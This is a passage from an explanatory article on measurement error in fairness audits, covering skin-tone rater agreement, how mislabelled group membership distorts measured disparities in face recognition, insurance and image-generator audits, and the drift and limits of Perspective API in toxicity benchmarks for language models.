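Kendall's W measures only whether raters put the patients in the same order, and these raters ordered them almost identically. They disagreed on which numbers to assign, and the third annotator's ratings differed most. Each annotator was also consistent when rating the same image three times, with a reliability of at least 0.88. Reporting only the first row would make the labels look excellent, while reporting only the last would make them look close to useless.

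With so few annotators, one unusual person can also determine the result. The 95% confidence interval for the Fitzpatrick ICC ran from 0.02 to 0.87, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no agreement to very good agreement among annotators in general.

### What more raters can fix

Averaging several ratings gives a steadier label than a single rating. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the gain. If r is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

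R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula follows from the ICC. Averaging doesn't change the differences between items, but it divides the variance of the random error by k because raters' mistakes partly cancel out. With r = 0.39, three raters give 1.17/1.78, or 0.66, and ten give 0.86. This accounts for much of the gap in the hospital results, where the ICC of 0.66 is for the average of three annotators. The corresponding ICC for one annotator is about 0.39, close to the alpha of 0.41, so a single annotator's labels will be less reliable than the 0.66 suggests.

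Groh and colleagues tested how the number of ratings per image affects agreement with a dermatologist. The labelling company Scale AI had collected hundreds of ratings for each of their textbook photographs. The researchers repeatedly drew small random sets of these ratings, averaged each set and compared the averages with the types the first dermatologist had assigned. The correlation was 0.74 with three ratings per image and 0.84 with twelve. Doubling to 24 added only about 0.02, and the correlation levelled off near 0.88.

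The Spearman-Brown formula fits these numbers well. The correlation between an average and an outside standard grows with the square root of the average's reliability, R, and a single-rating reliability of about 0.45 with a ceiling of 0.88 reproduces all three. At 24 ratings the crowd's average is about 95% reliable, so a second crowd of 24 would produce almost the same averages, but adding more ratings still can't raise the correlation with the dermatologist above 0.88. Part of the gap between 0.88 and a perfect correlation comes from the dermatologist's random errors, which no number of crowd workers can reduce. The rest comes from consistent differences in how the crowd and the dermatologist see skin.

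### Dermatologists, crowds and an algorithm

In the full study, Groh and colleagues used 460 images, 320 from the textbooks and 140 from online atlases, to test whether a cheaper alternative could replace a dermatologist. They compared the three dermatologists with crowds from Scale AI and Centaur Labs, and with software that calculated ITA from the pixels and converted it to a Fitzpatrick type. On the textbook images, the dermatologists' types correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.86, and the crowds' types correlated with the dermatologists' at 0.83 to 0.88. The software's types correlated with the dermatologists' at only 0.52 to 0.57, even though the researchers had set its cutoffs to match the dermatologists as closely as possible.

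Software gives the same answer every time it processes the same image, so in one sense it is perfectly reliable. But its answers were poor because it often failed to tell skin from other things. For instance, it tended to include white underwear in its colour estimate for people with dark skin, a mistake no human rater would make.

Centaur's screening built in some of the agreement that the study then measured. To qualify, workers had to match reference labels on at least 40% of 25 images, and they had to stay above that level. On the textbook images, those labels came from one of the dermatologists. The rule therefore excluded people who saw skin differently. It can't explain all of the crowds' success, since Scale AI's workers faced no such rule and did just as well.

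Average agreement also hid a group of difficult images. Groh and colleagues chose half of the 140 atlas images because the two crowds' ratings differed by more than one type, which happened for about 9% of the whole collection. On these images, the dermatologists' correlations with one another fell to between 0.59 and 0.66. The crowds' correlations with the dermatologists ranged from 0.32 to 0.63, and the software's were close to zero. Groh and colleagues sensibly recommend sending such images to experts and leaving the rest to the crowd.

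The dermatologists told the researchers that their answers might not match the skin types they would assign in person, where they could see the whole body and ask about sunburn.

### Errors that raters share

Spearman-Brown assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. A rating can be written as

rating = true value + shared bias + individual error

Averaging over more raters shrinks the last term towards zero and leaves the middle one untouched, as with the overstated heights on dating sites.

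Shared bias can raise the agreement coefficient. Suppose the true tones have a variance of 2 and each rater's individual error has a variance of 1, so the ICC is 0.67. Now add a two-step gap between the ratings of Black and White faces with the same measured lightness, like the one Cook and colleagues found. If half the faces belong to each group and both groups have the same range of true tones, the gap adds 1 to the variance between faces. The ICC rises to 0.75, even though the labels are less accurate. The ICC for the average of ten raters is 0.97, but the correlation between the average rating and the true tone cannot exceed √(2/3), or about 0.82, with any number of raters.

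An experiment in *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) suggests that this could happen in practice. In it, 165 people in the United States each rated six photographs. Some saw portraits, and others saw close-ups of skin conditions with no complete face. The researchers also varied the colours along the bottom of the rating line, which came from either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk scale and ran either from light to dark or from dark to light. Each person marked the lowest and highest plausible points on the line. The width of that range measured the rater's own uncertainty, and the spread of the marks across people measured disagreement.

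Only the type of image had a significant effect on agreement between raters, who agreed more about portraits than about patches of skin. A face might make the lighting easier to judge, but it also reveals the person's apparent race, and Barrett and colleagues point out that raters may have used it. If they did, some of the extra agreement came from a shared assumption about what people of that race look like, which would raise the agreement coefficient while making the labels less accurate.

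The order of the colours affected how uncertain raters were but not how much they agreed with one another. Their ranges tended to be narrower when the line ran from dark to light, except for close-ups rated with the Fitzpatrick colours. The choice between Fitzpatrick and Monk had no significant effect on agreement either. This is weak evidence that the two scales are equally reliable in ordinary use, because raters marked a continuous line instead of choosing among six or ten categories. The sample was also 78% White, so Barrett and colleagues had little chance of finding out whether a rater's own skin tone matters.

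Raters in one place can also share a bias that raters elsewhere don't have. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), a mostly Google team that included Monk, looked for such biases in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*. They used 1,515 images of 19 people whose skin tones covered Monk's whole scale, and Monk approved the reference shade for each person. Trained annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines then rated the images, with five people in each country rating each image.

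Annotators within each country agreed closely, with ICCs for a single rating between 0.86 and 0.94, but ratings differed significantly between countries. A project that hired all its annotators in one country would have seen a high ICC and no sign that annotators elsewhere would give different ratings. The same pattern appeared in 86,809 faces from Open Images, a large public collection, where ICCs were about 0.88 to 0.91. Those faces were mostly light-skinned, so the high agreement there doesn't depend on an even spread of shades, as it largely does in *Skin Tone in the Wild*. With so many faces, though, even a tiny difference between countries would be statistically significant.

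In a smaller comparison, five professional photographers in India mostly placed one person between shades 3 and 5, while five in the United States mostly chose shades 5 to 7. Monk's own label for that person was 6. The two groups differed significantly on only three of 36 photographs, and chance alone would produce about two, so the evidence for a regional difference is only suggestive. Schumann and colleagues had chosen photographers after a pilot in which some dermatologists tried to judge the skin hidden under people's clothes. Those dermatologists might have agreed closely with one another while rating something other than the skin in the picture.

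Schumann and colleagues used the Spearman-Brown formula to decide how many annotators a project needs. When an image's lighting is poor or unknown, they recommend at least ten annotators, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three in total. For well-lit photographs, one from each region is probably enough. Using this many annotators is expensive, and the team spent about $780,000 on crowd annotation for its own study. But ten annotators from five regions give better information than ten from one, because a bias specific to one region shows up as disagreement and partly averages out.

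Combining ratings from the five regions worked fairly well by the study's own standard. The median rating was within one shade of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people, and the average distance from his labels was 0.78 of a shade in both good and bad light. But Monk's labels are one expert's judgments of photographs, so the result shows that annotators can learn to use the chart as its designer does. If Monk and the annotators in all five regions judged some faces to be darker than an instrument would measure, every figure in the study could have been the same.

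## How labelling errors shrink, create or misattribute a disparity

When an annotator gives someone the wrong group label, the model's result on that person goes into the wrong group's average. If annotators everywhere see certain light-skinned people as dark, an audit will count the model's failures on those people as failures on dark skin. The effect on the measured gap depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the mislabelled images are unusually hard for the model.

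### Random errors shrink a gap

Suppose an auditor compares a model's error rates on groups A and B. A fraction a of the images labelled A really show people in group A, and a fraction b of those labelled B really show people in group B. The true error rates are e_A and e_B. Assume that the auditor scores the model's failures correctly, and that labelling mistakes have nothing to do with those failures. Mislabelled people from group B then have the same error rate as everyone else in group B, and each measured rate is a mixture:

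measured rate for A = a × e_A + (1 − a) × e_B

measured rate for B = b × e_B + (1 − b) × e_A

Subtracting one from the other gives

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × (e_A − e_B)

If 80% of the labels in each group are right, the measured gap is 0.6 times the true gap. True error rates of 15% and 5% are measured as 13% and 7%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 6 points. The auditor would need nearly three times as many images to detect the smaller gap as reliably. If the shares of correct labels in the two groups add up to 100%, the measured gap is zero whatever the true gap is, because the labels are then unrelated to actual group membership.

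In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove the same result in terms of the shares of wrong labels and use it to train fairer models. For example, if the labels have a multiplier of 0.6, a developer who wants a true gap of at most 5 points should aim for a measured gap of at most 3.

The fractions a and b depend on how common each group is as well as on the raters' accuracy. Suppose raters correctly label 90% of both light-skinned and dark-skinned people. With 500 people in each group, a and b are both 0.9 and the multiplier is 0.8. With 900 light-skinned people and 100 dark-skinned people, the raters put 90 people from each group in the "dark" category. Half the people in that category are now mislabelled, so the multiplier falls to 0.49 and a 10-point gap looks like 4.9 points.

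*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives a real example, in which a language model labelled job adverts as remote or not. In one set, the model wrongly labelled only 10 of 3,502 non-remote jobs as remote, an error rate of 0.3%. But it found only 16 of the 60 remote jobs, so 10 of the 26 adverts it labelled remote, or 38%, were wrong. Most face collections contain far more light-skinned people than dark-skinned people, so mislabelled people make up a larger share of the group labelled dark-skinned, which is the group auditors usually worry about.

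### How label errors create a gap

Labelling errors can also create a gap where none exists, if something that misleads raters, such as poor exposure, also makes the model fail. Suppose a test set has 100 photographs of light-skinned people and 100 of dark-skinned people, with 20 underexposed photographs in each group. The model fails on 30% of underexposed photographs and 5% of normal ones, regardless of skin tone. Raters mislabel 10 of the underexposed photographs of light-skinned people as showing dark-skinned people. The model's true failure rate is 10% for both groups, but under the raters' labels it appears to be about 8% for light-skinned people and 12% for dark-skinned people.

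| Group | Normal photographs | Underexposed photographs | Expected failures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really light-skinned | 80 | 20 | 10 | 10% |
| Really dark-skinned | 80 | 20 | 10 | 10% |
| Labelled light | 80 | 10 | 7 | 7.8% |
| Labelled dark | 80 | 30 | 13 | 11.8% |

The audit reports a gap of 4 points, although 95% of the labels are right and the model treats both groups identically. Chance could easily explain a gap that size in 200 photographs but not in 20,000, where a significance test would give strong evidence of a disparity that doesn't exist. Rater agreement might also be very high, since every rater sees the same murky photographs.

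In this example the auditor could find the mistake by comparing photographs with similar exposure, where the groups' error rates match. But if a camera underexposes dark skin because its makers tuned it for light skin, poor exposure is part of the disparity, and adjusting for it would hide a real fault. Label errors can also hide a real gap. If raters label overexposed photographs of dark-skinned people "light", and the model often fails on them, those failures raise the error rate recorded for light-skinned people instead.

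Both effects appear in one set of car-insurance data. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) took the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code. They then inferred each voter's race from name and address, as regulators and companies often do when they don't have people's own answers. About 74% of the people labelled Black had reported being Black, and 86% of those labelled White had reported being White, so the multiplier for those two groups is almost exactly 0.6.

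| Extra premium compared with White voters (dollars a month) | Self-reported race | Inferred race, random errors only | Inferred race, actual premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

For the middle column, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's self-reported race, which removed any link between premiums and labelling mistakes. The gap between Black and White voters shrank to 1.71, close to the 1.59 that the two-group formula predicts. (The formula leaves out the Hispanic, Asian and other voters who also end up under the wrong label.)

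With actual premiums, the same labels made the gap look larger than it was, probably because both the inference and the premiums depend partly on where people live. The inference tends to label a White person in a mostly Black area as Black, and that person also has the area's premium. After adjusting for age, gender and neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with inferred race (2.27) than with self-reported race (1.74). The gap between Asian and White voters came out too small. Knowing how accurate the labels were would not have revealed the direction of either error.

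Errors are sometimes less strongly tied to the outcome than this. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) infers group labels to help choose fairer settings for a classifier, and reports results close to those that purely random errors would have produced. But an auditor has to check whether the errors are related to the outcome, because the random-error formula assumes they aren't.

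### Mistaking an effect of lightness for an effect of race

Noise in one measurement can also lead an auditor to attribute a disparity to the wrong cause. Howard and colleagues showed this in a simulation based on the 345 volunteers whose skin they had measured with a colorimeter. For each volunteer they generated a similarity score, the number a face-recognition system produces when it compares two photographs of the same person. Every score started at 0.8. Gender, age and measured lightness each had an effect of 0.01 (per standard deviation for age and lightness), and the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. Race had no effect on the scores.

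They then analysed the scores as an auditor might, with a regression that could include gender, age, lightness and race. To choose among these variables they minimised the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

where k is the number of quantities the model estimates and L is its likelihood, which is higher when the model fits the data better. An extra variable stays in only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty for adding it. Howard and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the volunteers, with new noise each time. They did all this once with the colorimeter's lightness readings and again with lightness calculated from loosely controlled photographs.

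| Source of the lightness values | Models that included lightness | Models that included race | Estimated effect of lightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorimeter | 97.2% | 16.5% | About 0.01 (correct) |
| Loosely controlled photographs | 29.2% | 99.6% | 0.003 |

With colorimeter readings, the analysis nearly always found the true cause. Race appeared in 16.5% of the models, but selection by AIC includes an irrelevant variable about 16% of the time by chance, and the estimated effect of race in those models was negligible on average. With lightness measured from photographs, nearly every model included race and most left out lightness.

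This happened because self-reported race was a better measure of skin lightness than the photographs were. Among these volunteers, race had a correlation of about 0.85 with the colorimeter reading, while lightness measured from the photographs had a correlation of only 0.45. The regression kept race because it predicted the scores better, and an auditor who accepted the result would have concluded that the system treated people differently by race regardless of skin tone.

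The mistake would probably be less common in a sample that wasn't limited to Black and White people, although lightness values from web pictures are likely even noisier. The same mistake could explain why Krishnapriya and colleagues linked face-recognition errors to race but not to Fitzpatrick ratings.

Howard and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance whether to use race or lightness, or to be cautious about whichever one they choose based on the analysis. Deciding on lightness in advance would keep race out of the model but wouldn't make the measurement more accurate. With a correlation of 0.45, the estimated effect of lightness would still be only about 0.0045, less than half the true figure.

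### Auditing Gemini and GPT images

In an audit of an image generator, the labels are the result. The auditor requests many pictures of people and reports what share look White, Black and so on. If the labeller recognises a share s of the White faces, and wrongly calls a share f of all other faces White, then

measured White share = s × true share + f × (1 − true share)

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) asked Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures of "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". Each model produced 400 images per prompt, for 3,200 in total. Software did all the labelling. It evened out the contrast, corrected the colours by treating the brightest part of the background as white, and picked out the skin on the face. It then sorted the skin pixels into four clusters, averaged the largest clusters,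 and found the nearest colour on the Monk scale, the Fitzpatrick scale and a third scale called PERLA. A "Fitzpatrick type" here is the closest of six colour swatches. DeepFace, a widely used face-analysis program, labelled race and gender.

DeepFace labelled 95.9% of the people Gemini generated and 96.9% of GPT's as White. Balestri didn't check DeepFace against human labels, but errors are very unlikely to explain a result this lopsided. Even if DeepFace recognised every White face, it would have to mislabel 93% of the other faces as White for the true share to be as low as half. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested DeepFace on 1,832 generated faces whose prompts had specified a race, and DeepFace was right 88% of the time.

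The same 88% accuracy makes the smaller categories unreliable. An error rate of 12% would mean about 190 wrong labels among each model's 1,600 images, but DeepFace labelled only 65 of Gemini's faces and 50 of GPT's as anything other than White. It labelled 42 of Gemini's faces and 6 of GPT's as Latino. Balestri found the overall racial difference between the models statistically significant, but a significance test accounts only for chance variation in the images produced, not for labelling errors. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) also found DeepFace weaker on Latino, Middle Eastern and Asian faces in generated images.

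The gender result is much less vulnerable to labelling errors. DeepFace classified 93.7% of the people in Gemini's images as women, compared with 29.4% in GPT's. It was right about gender 93% of the time in the test on 1,832 faces, so mislabelling can't plausibly explain the 64-point difference.

The people in Gemini's images also measured as darker-skinned, by between 0.6 and 1.6 Monk shades depending on the prompt. Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background changed apparent skin tone by more than one shade. He also noticed that the models often gave women blush and warm-toned makeup, which made their skin measure as darker. Since Gemini mostly drew women and GPT mostly drew men, makeup may explain some of the difference between the models. The measurements support a claim about the colours in the images, but they don't establish that Gemini depicts people with naturally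 darker skin.

Between 89% and 94% of GPT's pictures, depending on the prompt, matched Fitzpatrick types I and II, the lightest, and none matched V or VI, the darkest. But DeepFace labelled 38 of the people in GPT's pictures Black, and only about four pictures matched type IV, so at least 34 of those people were matched to type III or lighter. Either DeepFace mislabelled them or the colour matching made their skin too light. Dark skin is clearly rare in GPT's default pictures, but the complete absence of types V and VI may be an artefact of the software.

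### An audit that uses surnames, places and jobs

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, borrowed an idea from American discrimination law, which accepts features such as a surname or neighbourhood as indirect evidence about race. They asked three image generators for a person with a particular surname, from a particular place or in a particular job. They used 50 prompts of each kind and generated 100 images per prompt, or 15,000 images per generator. They then compared the results with US census figures for the same surnames, places and jobs.

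Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model that accepts images, labelled each face's race as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. To measure skin tone, the researchers used a neural network to find the visible skin, then converted the skin's average colour to L* (lightness) and hue. They didn't correct for lighting, although all the prompts were for plain ID-style photographs.

Two members of the team also labelled 300 randomly chosen images. Kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between each person and Gemini. For the Hispanic category, kappa among all three was only 0.463, and Gemini tended to choose "Hispanic" for faces that the people labelled White.

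All three generators produced too few Black people relative to census figures, and this finding is robust to labelling errors. Gemini labelled 172 faces from Google's Imagen 4 Fast as Black, or 1.1% of its images. If Gemini had missed half of the Black faces, the true share would still be only 2.3%, while the census figure for some of the surnames and places is above 40%. The finding that Imagen produced too many White people is also robust, because Gemini tended to label White faces Hispanic, which would make the excess look smaller than it was. The same error undermines the finding that Imagen over-represented Hispanic people in its place prompts, because it would inflate the Hispanic count.

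Mucher and colleagues measure each generator's distance from the census by adding up the absolute differences between the generator's category shares and the census shares, then halving the total. The average distance was 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Imagen and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Moving 1% of the images to another category can change this figure by up to 0.01, so a very small number of labelling errors could account for the difference between Flux and Imagen. Labelling errors could explain Stable Diffusion's greater distance only if they moved about 14% of the images, nearly all in a direction that widened the gap, which is possible but unlikely.

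The skin-tone results are less certain. Faces labelled Black had an average L* of 31.5 in Stable Diffusion's images and 50.1 in Imagen's. This gap of almost 19 units is smaller than the roughly 23 units between Cook and colleagues' brightest and darkest cameras on the same real faces, so Imagen may simply make brighter pictures. The averages also depend on which faces Gemini labelled Black, and it gave that label to most faces with an L* below 40. If it used darkness as a cue, light-skinned Black people could be missing from both averages.

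### Checking a sample of the labels

An auditor can estimate how often the labels are wrong by relabelling a random sample of the images with a better method, such as self-report, an instrument or several trained raters. The sample has to come from the audited images, because error rates on other images may differ.

In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) show how checking a classifier's errors can support a finding. They used the FairFace classifier to label 56,000 faces from eight image generators, and found that asking for a "disgusted" person instead of a person cut the share of Asian faces from 26.3% to 2.1%. To check FairFace, they had the same generators draw people of specified races with each of the emotions in the audit. It confused Asian and White faces at most 2% of the time, far too rarely to explain a fall of 24 points. But a generator asked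 for an "Asian" person may draw a more stereotypical face than it otherwise would, which would make the faces in the check easier to classify.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether people could use the categories. Nineteen people identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. The researchers merged those three groups into "Others", which made the labels more reliable, but the audit could no longer detect a change from one of the three to another.

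A check for labelling errors should also count missing labels. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) compares the race that several tools infer from voters' names with the race those voters reported. Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, gave no label for 75.0% of Black voters, compared with 18.2% of Hispanic voters. Dropping unlabelled people would therefore exclude Black voters at about four times the rate of Hispanic voters.

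### Correcting the gap

If the errors are random, the auditor can reverse the shrinkage by dividing the measured gap by the multiplier, a + b − 1. With a multiplier of 0.6, a measured gap of 6 points becomes 10. But the division also magnifies noise, and the multiplier is an estimate. If the auditor had checked 100 labels in each group and found 80 right in both, the multiplier could plausibly be between 0.49 and 0.71. The corrected gap would then be between about 8 and 12 points, even before allowing for chance in the measured gap.

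When errors are linked to the outcome, this correction can make the estimate less accurate. In the insurance data, it would raise the measured Black–White gap from $3.42 to $5.70, more than twice the true gap of $2.66. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) assumes, much as Lamy and colleagues do, that everyone with the same inferred label is equally likely to be mislabelled. An auditor should test this assumption on the checked sample by comparing the model's error rates for correctly and incorrectly labelled people from the same true group.

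Another approach keeps the uncertainty in each label. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) proposes weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group, so someone with a 60% chance of being in group A counts as 0.6 of a person in group A and 0.4 in group B. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but the estimate can still be biased if the outcome depends on group membership in ways the probabilities don't capture.

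*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) argues that inferred labels alone generally can't determine the size of a disparity, and recommends reporting the range of values that fit the data. In the example of the underexposed photographs, suppose we know that 10 of the 110 people labelled dark-skinned are really light-skinned, but not which 10. If the model succeeded on all 10, the true error rates are 13% for dark-skinned people and 7% for light-skinned people. If it failed on all 10, the rates are 3% and 17%. The error rate for dark-skinned people could therefore be 6 points higher or 14 points lower than for light-skinned people, so the audit can't determine which group the model serves worse.

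The auditor can narrow the range by checking more labels, and can choose which ones to check. The audit contains only 20 failures, 13 labelled dark and 7 labelled light. Carefully relabelling those photographs would show that 10 belong to each group. Each group has 100 people, so both failure rates are 10% and the gap disappears.

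## Categories borrowed to judge language models

In the last example, relabelling 20 photographs settled the question because the auditor could find out who had light or dark skin. Evaluators have no such way to check whether a chatbot's reply is toxic, so they depend even more on the categories they start with. Many of these categories, like the Fitzpatrick types, come from another field. For years, researchers tested language models for toxic text with a tool built to moderate newspaper comments, and some researchers give models personality questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people.

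### A tool for comment sections

Jigsaw, a Google unit, launched Perspective API in 2017. According to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), the project grew out of a meeting with women targeted by an online harassment campaign. Moderators couldn't keep up with the volume of comments, so Jigsaw offered a service that automatically scored websites' comments between 0 and 1. Moderators could use the scores to sort their queue or to warn people before they posted. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation, because the software would make mistakes, and against using the scores to judge someone's character.

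To train the main model, Jigsaw had crowdworkers rate comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. Their instructions defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

The public definition of toxicity, in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, is narrower than the annotators' instructions. It requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that the annotators could label a comment toxic for rudeness alone. They could therefore label a rude joke toxic even if it was unlikely to make anyone leave and so didn't meet the public definition.

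### What a score of 0.8 means

Perspective might give "You are an idiot" a score of 0.8 because eight in ten people would perceive it as toxic, according to a passage from its documentation quoted in a GitHub discussion. On this reading, the score estimates what share of readers would call a text toxic, like the scores in the news-site comments that Jo and colleagues used. Rieder and Skop conclude that the score doesn't reflect severity. A mild insult that almost everyone finds rude can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that few readers notice. Jigsaw trained a separate "severe toxicity" model on the same ratings, but its output is also a probability.

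Hartmann and colleagues reject even the reading of the score as the share of readers who would find a comment toxic, partly because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose 80% of the comments scored 0.8 in that dataset are toxic, and the model separates toxic from harmless comments equally well in a forum where only 5% are toxic. The odds that a comment with that score is toxic would fall from 4 to 1 in the dataset to 4 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.21, in the forum, so only about 17% of such comments there would be toxic. The documentation describes what Jigsaw wanted the score to mean, but researchers would have to check that meaning against people's ratings of the texts they are studying.

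### From comments to model benchmarks

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective to test language models. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's range, and cut each sentence in half to use the first half as a prompt. A model completed each prompt 25 times, and Perspective scored the completions. Any text that scored at least 0.5 counted as toxic. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic completion for half of the non-toxic prompts.

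That figure sounds alarming partly because the model completed each prompt 25 times. If every completion had the same 2.7% chance of being toxic, that would be enough to produce the figure. Perspective's mistakes add up in the same way. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless completions will flag at least one completion in 22% of sets of 25 harmless completions.

The cutoff also changes what the test measures. If the score is a share of readers, the cutoff labels a swear word that bothers six readers in ten as toxic, but not a remark that horrifies four in ten. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective with their own judgments on two samples of 100 texts. Agreement was 88% on text from the web but 80% on text written by GPT-2, and the correlation was 0.83 for the web text but 0.65 for the GPT-2 text. The benchmark used Perspective to judge machine-written text, where it was less accurate.

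HELM, a broad Stanford benchmark suite, then used both the prompts and the tool. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced it, gives a better reason than precedent for choosing Perspective over newer detectors, which is that researchers had studied Perspective thoroughly and knew its limitations. The paper also acknowledges that judging toxicity properly takes more context, and more clarity about who is judging, than HELM could provide.

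Later users were less careful about what the Perspective score meant. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, used 0.5 as the line between "safe" and "unsafe" completions, although Jigsaw had asked its annotators about rudeness and whether a comment would make people leave a discussion. A polite explanation of how to poison someone could score below 0.5 and count as safe. Choosing a different cutoff can't fix a mismatch like this. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's best F1 score at any cutoff was 0.33.

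A review found 223 papers that used Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter the models' training data. Using Perspective for both filtering and evaluation hides its errors. If it wrongly flags a kind of writing as toxic, a model trained without that writing will probably produce less of it and get a better toxicity score.

### Dialect mistaken for toxicity

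Such tools often wrongly flag African American English, for example. Sap, Card and colleagues, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators' toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets correlated with features of the dialect. Classifiers trained on those ratings were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. According to a summary from the University of Washington's Allen School (2019), classifiers wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English in one dataset, compared with 9% of those in general American English. In another, the figures were 26% and 5%. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of Twitter data.

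Those figures are for classifiers the researchers trained themselves. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) tested Perspective and other tools on YouTube and Twitter posts and on transcribed interviews. Heavy use of African American English could make speakers seem substantially more toxic than others discussing nearly the same subject. In one example, Perspective gave a text ending "The police murder us" a higher score than "African-Americans deserve to die respectfully."

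If all annotators misread a dialect in the same way, adding more of them can't correct the error, just as it couldn't correct the effect of race on skin-tone ratings. Jigsaw did look for bias, and reported early on that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. But its test swapped 51 identity terms into template sentences, which can't detect a problem with dialect.

### The same text with a new score

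Jigsaw also kept retraining the model. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes replacing it with a single multilingual model trained on 38 million labelled records from comments sent to the service. Jigsaw did not announce every update, and users couldn't stay on an old version.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts with Perspective to measure how its ratings had changed. Perspective rated 21,744 of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts as toxic in 2020 but only 11,676 in February 2023, a fall of 46% (the paper's text says 49%). Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored 0.75 or more, only about 5,000 still did.

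They also rescored the output of the 37 models in HELM, which had been running for about six months. HELM's main toxicity measure was the share of completions that Perspective flagged. On this measure, 13 models' scores and 24 models' ranks changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. A Microsoft model dropped two places although its score stayed the same.

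Work on making models less toxic had a similar problem. Researchers often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers and ran only their own method through the current version of Perspective. Since updates tended to lower scores, a new method could look better just because it was tested later. One method's worst-case toxicity score for the same text fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of its paper's acceptance. The updates may well have made Perspective better for moderators, who need it to recognise current slang, but researchers comparing models over several years needed it to stay the same.

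### After Perspective

Most research use of Perspective is now in the past. The service is still running in early December 2026, but its last day will be December 31, and Jigsaw is offering no help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool.

No single standard has replaced Perspective API. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public data, so it still uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with 13 fixed categories, but the model behind its "latest" label can change, which could repeat the problem with HELM. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are downloadable models that classify text using a definition of harm written in the prompt. An evaluator can keep a copy of the model, but two teams that write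 different policies are measuring different things. General-purpose AI judges have the same problem, and Jo and colleagues found that their toxicity scores also depend on the numeric scale in the prompt.

### Personality questionnaires for models

Psychologists' questionnaires usually ask people how well a statement describes them, and researchers have given the same items to language models. The most common questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Models tend to answer consistently, so the scores can be reliable, but it is harder to tell whether they predict anything.

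Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared 12 models' answers with their behaviour in tasks such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score sharply but had almost no effect on how often it gave in to a user's opinion. However, 82% of the largest Qwen model's associations ran in the human direction.

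One possible explanation, from *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), is that it is obvious what the questions measure, so a model can give the socially desirable answer. Another is that human traits are the wrong categories for describing models.

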